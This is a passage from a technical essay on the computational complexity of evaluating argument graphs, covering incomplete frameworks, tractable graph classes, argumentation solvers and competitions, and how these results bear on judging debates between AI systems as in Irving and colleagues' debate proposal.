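| Grounded | P | NP | coNP | NP |
| Stable, credulous | NP | NP | Π₂ᵖ | Σ₂ᵖ |
| Stable, skeptical | coNP | Σ₂ᵖ | coNP | Σ₂ᵖ |
| Preferred, credulous | NP | NP | Π₂ᵖ | Σ₂ᵖ |
| Preferred, skeptical | Π₂ᵖ | Σ₃ᵖ | Π₂ᵖ | Σ₃ᵖ |

Possible acceptance adds "there exists a completion" to the front of the original question, and necessary acceptance adds "for every completion". If the original question begins with the same quantifier, the two merge and the complexity class stays the same. If it begins with the opposite quantifier, the problem moves up a level in the polynomial hierarchy.

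Under the stable rule, deciding whether an argument is necessarily skeptically accepted, meaning that it belongs to every stable extension of every completion, stays in coNP. To show that it is not, someone can present a completion and a stable extension of it that lacks the argument, and the judge can quickly check both. Necessary credulous acceptance requires every completion to have some stable extension containing the argument. Different completions may need different extensions, so the quantifiers alternate and the problem rises to Π₂ᵖ.

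Skeptical acceptance under the preferred rule already has the form "for every admissible set there is a larger one". Requiring acceptance in every completion of the debate puts another "for every" in front, which merges with the first. Possible acceptance puts "there exists a completion" in front instead, which gives three alternating quantifiers and moves the problem to the third level of the polynomial hierarchy.

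The grounded rule has no quantifier that the one over completions could merge with, so uncertainty takes the problem out of P (assuming P and NP differ). *Credulous and Skeptical Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (Baumeister, Neugebauer and Rothe, 2018) proves this by modifying the standard translation of formulas into graphs. In one version, each positive literal is an uncertain argument that attacks its negation, and the negation no longer attacks back. A variable is true if its positive literal is present and false if it is absent, so each completion corresponds to one assignment. The three-clause formula from the previous section gives 16 completions, and φ is accepted in ten of them because ten assignments satisfy the formula.

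None of these completions contains a cycle, so all the rules give the same result on each one and the judge can evaluate it quickly. The problem is hard only because there are so many completions, and only when arguments can have several targets, as when one literal answers two clauses. On a tree with independently uncertain items, a judge can avoid an exponential search by working up from the last replies and noting whether each argument could be accepted and whether it could be rejected.

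An item is relevant if, for some way of settling the other items, including or leaving out that item changes whether the argument is accepted. Under the stable rule, either acceptance or non-acceptance is a claim about every extension. The definition of relevance therefore has "there exists a way of settling the other items" followed by "for every extension", so relevance is in Σ₂ᵖ for skeptical acceptance even though necessary acceptance stays in coNP.

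The difficulty also depends on which verdict the judge is about to give. Before accepting an argument, the judge needs to check that it is accepted in every completion, and before rejecting it, that it is accepted in none. It follows from the table that, for skeptical acceptance under the preferred rule, confirming that a rejection will stand is Π₃ᵖ-complete, a level above confirming an acceptance. For credulous acceptance, confirming a rejection is coNP-complete, a level below confirming an acceptance, which is Π₂ᵖ-complete.

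These papers do not discuss AI debate, but the grounded results suggest that the side that wants to continue should have the burden of proof. That side can name a completion that reverses the verdict, and the judge can check it by computing one grounded extension. Unless NP equals coNP, the side that wants to stop has no comparably short proof, in general, that no completion does so.

### Tests and shortcuts

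Baumeister and colleagues built a program that uses a satisfiability solver and tested it on graphs from a 2017 competition, making 5% to 20% of the arguments, attacks or both uncertain at random. The program took about ten seconds on average to decide necessary acceptance under the grounded rule. More uncertainty did not slow it down on problems in NP and coNP, but did on problems at the second and third levels of the polynomial hierarchy. For possible skeptical acceptance under the preferred rule, it ran out of time on 822 graphs, while a simpler program that tried the completions one by one ran out of time on 3,001.

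The ten-second average may understate how long the method would take as a stopping test. Only 6% to 8% of the answers in those runs were "yes". A "no" requires finding just one completion in which the argument is not accepted, while a "yes" requires ruling out all such completions. A judge would normally ask when the debate seemed finished, so "yes" would presumably be more common. The same experiments also give some idea of how fragile verdicts are. Under the stable rule, the argument was skeptically accepted in 56% of solved cases with no uncertainty, but necessarily skeptically accepted in only 21% when the probability of uncertainty was 20%. Replies in a debate would be planned rather than random, so the figures there might be quite different.

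A judge can also accept a faster test that misses some stable cases. Mailly and Rossit describe an earlier algorithm of this kind for arguments built from rules, whose running time grows with the square of the number of literals and rules. It is right whenever it classifies the topic as stable, and the cases it misses lead only to unnecessary questions. According to Odekerken and colleagues, algorithms from this line of research run in an intake system for reports of online trade fraud, which hundreds of people have used every day since September 2019. That system has a fixed list of facts it can ask about, but an open debate has no such list.

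Asking about a whole position instead of a single argument can also save work. In *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments*, Xiong and Zhang (2025) consider whether a given set of arguments is an extension in every completion. For admissible, stable and complete sets, they show that a polynomial-time method can find which uncertain items are relevant to that question. Such a method can also find the strongly relevant items, which must be settled on every route to a stable answer. They found no such method for the grounded rule, and the preferred rule remains hard.

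Admissible sets show why this is easier. If all members of a set are certain, the judge can assume the worst case, where every uncertain attack on the set is real and every uncertain attack from it is not. If the set is still admissible, it is admissible in every completion. In the parcel dispute, {B, D} passes this test, so B is credulously accepted under the preferred rule whatever the judge learns about the photograph or Clara. A debater who commits to one position therefore makes it easier to decide when to stop, though if that position fails the test, other sets may still defend some of its arguments.

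### Arguments that someone must first derive

So far the arguments have been given in advance. In assumption-based argumentation, they are built from assumptions, which stand unless somebody successfully objects, and rules for drawing conclusions. An argument is a derivation of a conclusion from some assumptions. It attacks another argument if its conclusion contradicts an assumption the other relies on.

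A short debate can produce a very large argument graph. Suppose a conclusion depends on twenty intermediate claims, and each claim has two alternative grounds. The debaters can write this down with only 40 assumptions and 41 rules, but choosing one ground for each claim gives 2²⁰ (more than a million) arguments for the conclusion. A method that is fast relative to the number of arguments may therefore be slow relative to the length of what the debaters wrote.

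Programs can avoid building all these arguments. *Instantiations and Computational Aspects of Non-Flat Assumption-based Argumentation* (2024) describes algorithms that search directly for sets of assumptions, in systems where rules can also derive assumptions. For the complete rule, the algorithm generates a conflict-free set from which the queried statement follows, then checks that the set defends itself and contains every assumption it defends. Credulous acceptance under the stable rule is NP-complete in these systems, as it is for ready-made graphs.

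Deciding acceptance can still be one level harder in the polynomial hierarchy for default logic, where single derivations are hard to check. *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010) credits Gottlob and Stillman with independent proofs in 1992 that credulous reasoning in default logic is Σ₂ᵖ-complete and skeptical reasoning is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Each is one level above the corresponding result for stable extensions of a ready-made graph. Dunne found that the ideal rule also becomes harder, because his method for computing the ideal extension relies on answers about credulous acceptance, which is a Σ₂ᵖ question for default theories instead of an NP one.

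Building arguments from premises also complicates the stability question. If a debater may later withdraw a premise, every argument that uses it becomes uncertain, and those arguments will either all remain or all be removed. The incomplete graphs described here treat uncertain arguments as independent, so they include completions in which only some of these arguments remain. A judge using such a graph might keep a debate open because of a combination that could never occur.

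### Stopping anyway

Uncertainty does not raise the complexity class of skeptical acceptance under the stable or preferred rule, even when the judge must check that an argument stays accepted in every completion of the debate. The grounded rule loses most of its computational advantage, since its version of that check is coNP-complete, like skeptical acceptance under the stable rule.

A judge can also avoid asking whether the verdict could still change by using a fixed stopping rule, such as the limit on statements in Irving and colleagues' debate game. If the judge treats the record when the debate stops as a complete argument graph, there are no completions to consider. Under the grounded rule, the verdict is then quick to compute once somebody has settled which arguments and attacks the graph contains.

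The verdict of an unfinished debate is provisional, and it may favour whoever speaks last. Under the grounded rule, an unanswered final statement counts in full, like the accusation of terrorism in Dung's quarrel. The rules of competitive debating often forbid new arguments in the closing speeches for this reason. A judge of AI debates could forbid them too, or could let the losing side name one reply that would reverse the verdict. The judge would then reopen the debate only if that reply looked sound.

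## The case that debate graphs are easy to evaluate

The order of statements in a finished debate can make its graph easy to evaluate. If each reply attacks only earlier statements, every chain of attacks leads further back in the transcript, so the graph has no cycles. The hardness proofs do not apply to such graphs, because their constructions depend on pairs of literals that attack each other.

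Debates in which speakers take turns, including the game Irving and colleagues proposed, seem to produce this order naturally. On this view, the hard graphs come from logical formulas, and a judge of real debates will rarely see one.

### One pass backwards

Suppose two AI systems, Pro and Con, debate whether a bridge can reopen after repairs. The last two columns of the table show which statements the judge should accept (in) or reject (out) if the debate stops after six statements and if it stops after seven.

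| No. | Statement | Attacks | Stop after six | Stop after seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pro: The bridge is safe to reopen. | none | out | in |
| 2 | Con: An inspector found a crack in the deck. | 1 | out | out |
| 3 | Pro: Contractors have repaired the crack. | 2 | in | in |
| 4 | Con: The load test used too light a lorry. | 1 | in | out |
| 5 | Pro: Engineers repeated the test with a heavier one. | 4 | out | in |
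| 6 | Con: The gauge in the second test was faulty. | 5 | in | out |
| 7 | Pro: A technician checked the gauge that morning. | 6 | not made | in |

A judge can find the labels by working back from the last statement. If the debate stops after six statements, nothing attacks 6, so it is in. Statement 5 is therefore out, so 4 has no accepted attacker and is in. Statement 3 is in because it has no attackers, so 2 is out. Statement 1 is out because 4 attacks it. Adding statement 7 reverses the labels of 6, 5, 4 and 1, and Pro wins.

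One pass from the last statement to the first is enough to label every statement accepted or rejected, because a statement's attackers all come later in the transcript and the judge has already labelled them. The method also works when a reply attacks several earlier statements, so the graph need not be a tree. Even if each of 1,000 statements attacked every earlier one, there would be only 499,500 attacks, which a computer could process in a fraction of a second.

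Dung's four rules agree on graphs without cycles, so the judge also doesn't have to choose between them. Dvořák and Dunne note that the ideal and semi-stable rules, which are much harder to apply in general, give the same result on these graphs.

The case is weakest in assuming that statements attack only earlier statements. Suppose Con answers statement 3 with photographs that show the crack still open. The contractors' repair log and the photographs contradict each other, so each is a reason to doubt the other. If the judge draws only the later statement's attack, the photographs are accepted because Con produced them second. Pro could then get the log accepted by repeating it as a new statement. If the judge draws both attacks, the graph has a cycle, and the grounded rule leaves the log and the photographs undecided.

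A judge can keep the graph free of cycles by deciding which statement in each contradiction outweighs the other. These decisions may be reasonable, but they require the judge to weigh evidence before the labelling starts.

### Cycles that cause no difficulty

Some graphs with cycles are also easy to evaluate. In a cycle with an even number of arguments, every second argument can be accepted together, which gives two rival positions. In a cycle with an odd number, like the ring of three witnesses in the parcel dispute, only the empty set is admissible. Dvořák and Dunne report that any graph with two or more complete extensions contains an even cycle. A graph without even cycles therefore has only one complete extension, the grounded extension, which is also its only preferred extension. Computing it settles every question about acceptance under those rules. But two statements that contradict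 each other form a cycle of length two, so this result does not help with a debate that contains even one direct contradiction.

Ruling out odd cycles helps less. The preferred and stable rules then agree, so skeptical acceptance under the preferred rule is coNP-complete rather than Π₂ᵖ-complete. It is still coNP-hard because the graphs used to prove hardness for the stable rule have no odd cycles.

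Another easy case is a symmetric graph, in which every attack is mutual. A judge who recorded only which statements contradict each other would produce such a graph. Each statement then attacks all its attackers, so any conflict-free set is admissible. If no statement contradicts itself, every statement is credulously accepted under the preferred and stable rules, and only statements that no other statement contradicts are skeptically accepted. The judge can read off these results immediately, but they do not help to decide any disputed point. If some statements contradict themselves, credulous acceptance under the stable rule is NP-complete again.

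### Two sides that never contradict themselves

The most promising easy class for debate is bipartite graphs, which allow direct contradictions between the two sides. A graph is bipartite if its arguments can be divided into two groups with no attacks inside either group. A debate has such a graph if each debater is consistent, so that every attack is on an opponent's argument. Dvořák and Dunne describe an algorithm, which Dunne published in 2007, that finds all the credulously accepted arguments of a bipartite graph in polynomial time.

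Suppose the bridge debate continues with these arguments:

- P1: The repair log is right, and the photographs are misdated.
- P2: The road lanes can open.
- P3: The load test shows that the pier under the footpath is steady.
- P4: The footpath can open.
- C1: The photographs are right, and the log is wrong.
- C2: The crack makes the road lanes unsafe.
- C3: The gauge in the load test was faulty.
- C4: The pier under the footpath has shifted.

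P1 and C1 attack each other. P1 also attacks C2, which attacks P2. C3 attacks P3, P3 attacks C4, and C4 attacks P4.

The algorithm starts with everything Pro said and removes whatever that set cannot defend:

1. Start with {P1, P2, P3, P4}. P1 defends itself against C1 and defends P2 against C2. P3 defends P4 against C4. Nothing attacks C3, so P3 has no defence and must go.
2. In {P1, P2, P4}, nothing attacks C4 any longer, so P4 must go.
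3. {P1, P2} defends both its members. P1 and P2 are credulously accepted, and P3 and P4 are not.

It then does the same for Con. C1 defends itself and C2 against P1, C3 has no attackers, and C3 defends C4 against P3. The set {C1, C2, C3, C4} is admissible, so all four are credulously accepted.

Each round except the last removes at least one argument, so the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of arguments by more than one or two. The algorithm never has to guess, because Pro's and Con's arguments attack only each other. Pro's defence therefore needs none of Con's arguments, and Pro loses nothing by asserting all of its own at once, since they do not conflict. If the full set cannot defend an argument, no smaller set of Pro's arguments can.

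The same results also determine which arguments are skeptically accepted. A bipartite graph has no odd cycles, so the preferred and stable rules agree, and an argument is in every extension exactly when none of its attackers is credulously accepted. C3 meets this condition because it has no attackers, and C4 meets it because its only attacker, P3, is not credulously accepted. A judge can therefore conclude that the footpath must stay closed. The graph does not determine whether the road lanes can open, which depends on whether the judge believes the log or the photographs.

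### Split verdicts and alternative pleas

A judge might want to accept points from both sides, for example that the road lanes can open (P2) and that the pier has shifted (C4). These two are acceptable together because both belong to the set {P1, P2, C3, C4}. But deciding whether two arguments in a bipartite graph can belong to the same extension is NP-hard in general, according to Dvořák and Dunne, who also credit this result to Dunne.

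The difficulty arises only when the two arguments come from opposite sides. The algorithm ends with one admissible set for each side, and any two arguments in the same set are acceptable together. A judge can therefore rely on the algorithm to decide whether one side's case is defensible, but may not be able to rely on it for a verdict that accepts arguments from both sides.

We can see why by adapting a construction that Dvořák and Dunne use for a related result. It starts from formulas in which each clause contains only positive literals, such as "x₁ or x₂", or only negative ones, such as "not x₁ or not x₃". Deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable is still NP-hard. In the standard translation, positive literals attack positive clauses and negative literals attack negative clauses. Without φ, the argument that stands for the whole formula, the graph is bipartite. One group contains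 the positive literals and negative clauses, and the other contains the negative literals and positive clauses.

Two arguments, φ⁺ and φ⁻, now replace φ. The positive clauses attack φ⁺, and the negative clauses attack φ⁻. The graph is still bipartite. Each new argument is easy to defend alone, φ⁺ by making every variable true and φ⁻ by making every variable false. Defending both requires one assignment that satisfies all the clauses, so they are acceptable together exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

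Merging φ⁺ and φ⁻ back into φ turns the question about two arguments into a question about one. Clause arguments from both groups attack φ, so it belongs to neither group, and removing it would make the graph bipartite. *Augmenting Tractable Fragments of Abstract Argumentation* (Ordyniak and Szeider, 2011) proves that credulous acceptance is NP-hard on such graphs, and that skeptical acceptance under the preferred and stable rules is coNP-hard. The same results hold for graphs that become symmetric when one argument is removed. A judge therefore can't assume that a debate is easy to evaluate just because its graph is almost bipartite.

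Arguing in the alternative can create such a graph. Suppose a lawyer pleads absence to answer a neighbour who saw the client at the scene, and self-defence to answer injuries that show a deliberate blow. The pleas contradict each other, so the attacks connect five arguments in a loop: the claim of innocence, the neighbour's testimony, the plea of absence, the plea of self-defence and the evidence of the injuries. A loop of odd length, whichever way its attacks point, cannot be divided into two groups without an attack inside one of them. Removing the claim of innocence makes this graph bipartite.

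A judge can evaluate one pair of incompatible alternatives by trying each in turn. Thirty independent pairs give about a billion combinations, and the fast algorithm for bipartite graphs cannot be used to search them because it starts with all of a debater's arguments asserted together. If the debater had to choose one alternative from each pair, that side would be consistent again and the algorithm would apply.

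Adding a third debater also removes the advantage. Dvořák and Dunne report that dividing the arguments into three or more groups without internal attacks gives no computational benefit. Three consistent debaters can therefore produce a graph as hard to evaluate as any other.

### Removing a few arguments

Ordyniak and Szeider think graphs from real applications are unlikely to belong to any of the easy classes, but suggest that such graphs may be close to one. This is a reason for their method, which looks for a small set of arguments whose removal leaves a graph in an easy class. They call this set a backdoor, a term from research on satisfiability. They do not test the method on real graphs.

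Suppose removing k arguments, called the backdoor, breaks every cycle in the graph. Each argument in the backdoor must be "in", "out" or "undecided", which gives 3ᵏ combinations. Because the rest of the graph has no cycles, the usual labelling rules then settle the labels of all the remaining arguments for each combination. These labels may conflict with the ones guessed for the backdoor, so the method checks whether the arguments labelled "in" form a complete extension.

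The parcel dispute has two cycles, one between the gate log and the rota (A and B) and one among the witnesses (C, D and E). Removing B and C breaks both cycles, so there are nine combinations to try.

| B | C | Arguments labelled in | Complete extension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | in | B, C, E | no, B attacks C |
| in | out | B, D | yes |
| in | undecided | B | no, it also defends D |
| out | in | A, C, E | no, E attacks C |
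| out | out | A, D | no, nothing defends D |
| out | undecided | A | yes |
| undecided | in | C, E | no, E attacks C |
| undecided | out | D | no, nothing defends D |
| undecided | undecided | none | yes |

The three sets that pass are the graph's only complete extensions. The judge can compare them to find the preferred and stable extensions. The same method works if the only cycles in the remaining graph are odd, so here the judge can remove B alone and check three combinations instead of nine.

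The running time is 3ᵏ multiplied by a polynomial in the number of arguments, where k is the size of the backdoor. A graph with 200 arguments has about 10⁶⁰ subsets, but if removing a backdoor of ten arguments breaks every cycle, there are 59,049 combinations to check. A computer that checks a million combinations a second would finish in less than a tenth of a second. It would need about an hour for a backdoor of 20 arguments and more than six years for one of 30. The hard graphs built from formulas have large backdoors because each variable adds a separate cycle.

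Someone must also find the backdoor. Ordyniak and Szeider point out that a known graph algorithm can quickly find a smallest set that breaks every cycle, provided that set is small. When the set only has to break the even cycles, the method they give tries every set of k arguments. A graph with 200 arguments has about 2.5 billion sets of five.

A debate's transcript may reveal a usable backdoor. Attacks on earlier statements cannot form a cycle by themselves, so every cycle contains at least one statement that attacks a later one, and removing all such statements breaks every cycle. For example, if the judge draws mutual attacks for ten contradictions in a long debate and every other attack targets an earlier statement, the backdoor's size k is at most ten. The judge doesn't need to decide which statement in each pair is stronger, because the method tries all the possibilities.

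The method fails on graphs close to bipartite because fixing the label of one argument does not make the rest of the graph easy to evaluate. If the judge supposes that φ is in, the remaining arguments must defeat all the clause arguments at once, and the clause arguments are split between the two groups. This is the same difficulty as with split verdicts.

### Graphs that resemble trees

Another measure, treewidth, describes how closely a graph resembles a tree. Its definition ignores the direction of the attacks and puts the arguments into overlapping groups, called bags, that are arranged as a tree. Two arguments with an attack between them must share a bag, and the bags containing any given argument must form a connected part of the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width possible. A tree with at least one attack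 has treewidth 1. The parcel dispute has treewidth 2, because the bags {A, B}, {B, C} and {C, D, E} suffice and the ring of C, D and E needs a bag of three.

An algorithm can process the bags from the leaves of this tree to its root. For each bag, it records which ways of treating the arguments in it are compatible with the bags already processed, and discards all other details. The number of records per bag depends on the size of the bag, not on the length of the debate.

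*QBF as an Alternative to Courcelle's Theorem* (Lampis, Mengel and Mitsou, 2018) shows that, under the preferred rule, credulous acceptance takes time 2^O(k) · n for n arguments and treewidth k, where O(k) means at most a constant multiple of k. Skeptical acceptance takes 2^(2^O(k)) · n. For a fixed treewidth, doubling the number of arguments in a debate therefore roughly doubles either time.

The double exponential is a serious limitation because it grows so quickly: 2^(2⁵) is about four billion, and 2^(2⁶) is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Lampis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better at skeptical acceptance unless the exponential time hypothesis is false. This hypothesis is the widely accepted assumption that deciding whether a formula with three literals per clause is satisfiable takes exponential time in the number of variables.

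Treewidth can be small even when backdoors are large. Suppose a claim has 100 objections, each with its own reply, and each objection and its reply attack each other. Breaking every cycle means removing 100 arguments, so the backdoor method would have to try 3¹⁰⁰ combinations. But if we ignore the direction of the attacks, the graph is a tree, so its treewidth is 1. Backdoors can also be small when treewidth is large, since Ordyniak and Szeider show that graphs without directed cycles can have arbitrarily large treewidth. A program that evaluates debates could look for both small treewidth and small backdoors.

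A long debate may well have small treewidth if it deals with one topic before moving to the next. The opening claim can be relevant to every topic without raising the treewidth much, because adding one argument to every bag increases the width by only one. Treewidth becomes large when many statements from different topics attack each other, as they might if a debater kept returning to old points with new objections.

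### What solvers achieve

Most competitive programs don't depend on any of these structures and use satisfiability solvers instead. Lampis and colleagues give a compact translation of graphs into formulas, with two variables for each argument a. The variable in(a) is true if the set contains a, and hit(a) is true if the set attacks a. The formula requires the following:

- If a attacks b, then in(a) and in(b) are not both true.
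- hit(a) is true exactly when in(b) is true for some attacker b of a.
- If b attacks a and in(a) is true, then hit(b) is true.

Each solution is an admissible set. To test whether an argument is credulously accepted under the preferred rule, the program also requires the set to contain that argument. A graph with n arguments and m attacks gives 2n variables and n + 3m clauses, so the parcel dispute needs ten variables and 23 clauses.

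If the query is D, the solver sets in(D) to true. C attacks D, so hit(C) must be true, which requires B or E to be in the set. D attacks E, so the solver chooses B. B attacks its only attacker, A, so the solver returns {B, D}. If the query is C, the set must attack E, which attacks C. Only D attacks E, but C attacks D, so the formula has no solution.

Other programs use three variables for each argument, one for each label. *System Descriptions of the First International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation* (Thimm and Villata, 2015) includes two such programs. One of them, LabSAT, finds stable extensions by forbidding the undecided label.

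The latest results come from the sixth edition of this competition, known as ICCMA, held in 2025. Wallner (2026) announced the final results in *ICCMA 2025* the following February. *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation* (Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, 2025) describes the tests. The organisers selected 322 graphs from existing and new collections, each with at least 100 arguments. They chose the argument to query at random, excluding arguments that attack themselves or have no attackers. In the main track, each program had 1,200 seconds of processor time and 32 gigabytes of memory per graph.

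The organisers scored each program by its average time, counting 2,400 seconds for every graph on which it reached a limit. They did not list the share of graphs each program solved in this track, but the scores give a lower bound. For example, an average of 88.2 seconds over 322 graphs totals about 28,400 seconds, so the program reached a limit on at most 11 graphs. The table applies this calculation to the best scores in ICCMA's *Results and Data*, assuming that each average covers all 322 graphs.

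| Question | Best average score in seconds | Most failures possible | Least share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous, complete or preferred | 88.2 | 11 | 96.6% |
| Credulous, stable | 72.9 | 9 | 97.2% |
| Skeptical, stable | 103.2 | 13 | 96.0% |
| Skeptical, preferred | 127.2 | 17 | 94.7% |
| Credulous, semi-stable | 136.6 | 18 | 94.4% |
| Skeptical, semi-stable | 173.0 | 23 | 92.9% |
| Find the ideal extension | 200.1 | 26 | 91.9% |

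The best scores were lower on questions above the first level of the polynomial hierarchy, as theory would suggest, but the programs still solved most cases. Even the smallest test graph had twice as many arguments as a debate of fifty claims.

A judge can check some of these answers. A program had to supply a set as evidence when it found that an argument was credulously accepted, and a counterexample when it found that an argument was not skeptically accepted. Apostolakis and colleagues checked this evidence with a separate procedure. For the preferred rule, the counterexample could be an admissible set that attacks the argument, which is much easier to check than whether a set is maximal.

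A separate track allowed programs to give wrong answers and limited them to 60 seconds. The best program was right on 304 graphs for credulous acceptance under the complete rule and 306 for skeptical acceptance under the preferred rule. Both scores are about 95%, though random answers would be right about half the time.

Another track changed the graph between queries, as happens during a live debate. Only two programs entered, and their average scores for credulous acceptance under the complete rule were about 355 and 450 seconds, compared with 94 and 88 in the main track. The comparison is rough because each test in the changing track involved a sequence of queries.

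These results suggest that evaluating a debate graph would usually be feasible, but the competition did not use transcripts of AI debates. The closest evidence on realistic cases comes from its track for assumption-based argumentation, where programs build arguments from assumptions and rules. One set of tests came from a generator modelled on a real application, and Apostolakis and colleagues call these tests computationally simple for the competition's questions. Another set was designed to be hard. In that track, the best program's score for credulous acceptance under the complete rule was 294 seconds, which is consistent with up to 39 failures in 320 tests. The contrast suggests that graphs are easier to evaluate when they are not designed to be hard.

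### What the software leaves to the judge

All these programs start from a finished graph, so somebody must still assess every statement and attack. In the seven-statement bridge debate, no such program can determine whether the technician checked the gauge.

On an easy graph, assessing the statements and attacks takes up almost all of the time. A debate tree with 1,000 statements has 999 attacks. A person who spent one minute on each statement and each attack would need more than 33 hours and could still make mistakes, while a computer would label the tree in well under a second. A faster solver would therefore save the judge almost no time, and a substantial saving would require assessing fewer statements.

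## The case for showing the judge a single line of argument

A judge would have fewer statements to assess if the debaters chose which ones mattered. Irving and colleagues argue that a judge can leave this choice to two strong opponents. The right answer depends on the whole debate tree, but a single path through it is evidence about the rest if both debaters made their best statement at every turn. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best opening move depends on every possible continuation, but one game between strong players gives a spectator some evidence about which moves were good.

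### Alaska or Bali

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Even if the judge already feels sure, the debate continues until one side resigns because it has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. A judge who had forgotten about passports might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first statement, and then sure of Alaska after Alice's reply, not knowing about the expedited service.

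A full comparison would also cover beaches, the weather in February and every other destination, but the debaters can leave most of this out. If the judge can rank any two destinations, one statement from each debater is enough to find the best one. If Alice names any other destination, Bob can win by naming a better one, so Alice can win only by naming the best one first.

For this to work, a debater who switches arguments has to lose. If Alice answered "Bali" by proposing Hawaii, she would be admitting that Alaska was not the best choice, and Bob should win even if Hawaii is better than both. Irving and colleagues accept that this rule would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they have in mind debaters at the end of training, who already use the best arguments available.

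A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points. Competitive debaters lose marks for leaving a point unanswered, but if AI debaters had to answer everything, the debate would branch again and the judge would have to read the tree. Irving and colleagues expect that some judges will find this rule hard to accept. A judge who has heard one moving point and one weak one may still believe the moving point after the weak one turns out to be misleading. The rule also works badly in some cases, such as those that combine many weak clues, where one bad clue should not decide the matter. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the stated confidence is too high.

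### Labelling a tree by playing a game

We can make the argument about paths exact by treating the debate tree as an argument graph, in which each statement attacks the one it replies to. Now suppose two players start from the opening claim and take turns choosing an attacker of the latest statement, and a player with nothing to choose loses. Ludäscher and Xia (2023), in *Games and Argumentation*, point out that labelling arguments and solving a game of this kind follow the same rule, with the arrows reversed:

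- An argument is defeated (out) if it has an attacker that is not defeated.
- A position is won if it has a move to a position that is not won.

The player who must answer a statement can force a win exactly when that statement is out. Nothing attacks the last statement on a branch, so it is in, and the player who must answer it loses. Further up, a statement is in if all its attackers are out, and the opponent can then beat every reply. If one attacker is in, the statement is out, and the player wins by choosing that attacker. The opening claim is therefore in exactly when the side defending it can win against every line of attack.

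Ludäscher and Xia write about databases and logic rather than AI debate, but their equivalence shows what a judge could learn from one path. If every statement allows three replies and the debate runs for six rounds of reply, a judge who follows one path reads seven of the tree's 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,093 statements.

The judge must also assess whether the last of the seven statements is sound. If every branch has the same length and every statement counts as sound, whoever speaks last wins, and the opening claim's label doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. So a final statement should count as out if the judge finds it unsound. The judge needs to make only one of these assessments for a single path, but could need to make 729 to label the entire tree.

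The seven statements are not a proof. Bowers, Xia and Ludäscher (2024), in *On the Structure of Game Provenance and its Applications*, study which moves in a solved game explain its result. Applied to debate, their analysis means that an explanation of why a claim is accepted must include every objection to it, since any of them might have succeeded, but only one good answer to each. In the tree of 1,093 statements, a complete proof that the opening claim is accepted would have 1 + 3 + 3 + 9 + 9 + 27 + 27 = 79 statements. If the debate ran for twenty replies instead of six, the proof would have 177,145. That is a tiny fraction of the billions of statements in the tree, but still far too many for a person to check.

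### Everything in PSPACE

Irving and colleagues' main theorem describes how much a judge could in principle learn from single paths. It replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H that reads the question q and the statements, and it assumes that the debaters never make a mistake.

H(q, x₀, x₁, …) equals 1 if Alice wins after the statements x₀, x₁ and so on. As in the games that match the levels of the polynomial hierarchy, her statements are the "there exists" moves and Bob's are the "for all" moves, so each further statement moves the debate up one level. The theorem concerns debates whose number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question. For every problem in PSPACE, there is a judge H for which Alice can force a win exactly when the answer is yes:

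∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Irving and colleagues prove this in two lines by citing a textbook result that every problem in PSPACE has this form. We can also prove it directly, using a debate they describe for checking long simulations:

1. Take an algorithm that answers the question using s bits of memory, where s is polynomial in the question's length and includes everything needed to resume the computation. The algorithm has at most 2ˢ states, so it must finish within 2ˢ steps, or it would repeat a state and run forever. We can assume that it stays in its final state once it has finished, and that there is only one final state for "yes".
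2. Alice claims that the starting state leads to the "yes" state in 2ˢ steps, and names the state halfway through.
3. Bob says which half of the computation is wrong. Alice names the state halfway through that half, Bob chooses again, and so on.
4. After s halvings, they disagree about a single step, and the judge checks it against the algorithm's instructions.

If the answer is yes, Alice can win by naming the true states, whatever Bob chooses. If the answer is no, at least one half is false whichever state she names. Bob picks a false half every time, so the step the judge checks is also false. An algorithm with 40 bits of memory can run for about a trillion steps, but 40 halvings reduce the dispute to a single step.

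Debates of this length can only settle questions in PSPACE. A computer can work out who wins by exploring the tree one branch at a time, storing only the current path and the replies it has already tried at each step. This takes polynomial memory, though it may take exponential time.

The theorem is consistent with the ease of labelling a tree, because complexity theorists measure time against the length of the input. Ludäscher and Xia note that a program can solve any finite game in polynomial time if it has the full list of moves. A list of all the statements in a debate is as long as the tree, so labelling is fast by comparison. But the rules of a debate may fit on one page and still allow exponentially many statements. In the debate about the 40-bit algorithm, Alice has about a trillion choices for her first halfway state alone. Labelling that tree takes exponential time relative to the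 length of the rules, although each label is as easy to work out as before. Deciding who wins from the rules alone is PSPACE-complete.

### A million numbers and one check

Irving and colleagues also apply halving to counting primes. Suppose the question is how many of the 1,048,576 numbers from 0 to 1,048,575 are prime. The right answer is 82,025, but Alice says 82,026.

Alice must say how many of these primes are in the lower half of the range, and the judge subtracts that number from her total to get her count for the upper half. The two counts add up to her total, which is wrong, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob chooses a half with a wrong count, and Alice must divide that half in the same way. In the table, Alice puts the error in the lower half each time until only 0 and 1 are left.

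| Halvings so far | Numbers in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1,048,575 | 82,026 | 82,025 |
| 1 | 0 to 524,287 | 43,391 | 43,390 |
| 2 | 0 to 262,143 | 23,001 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 0 to 1,023 | 173 | 172 |
| 19 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At the last halving, Alice admits that 0 is not prime, which commits her to saying that 1 is. The judge knows that 1 is not prime, so Bob wins. Alice could have moved the error to other numbers, but she could not have avoided one because her total was wrong. If she had given the right total and the right count for every half, Bob would have had no winning reply.

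The judge has done some subtraction and tested one number for primality. Bob has had to identify the wrong half at all twenty stages, and the theorem assumes that he can.

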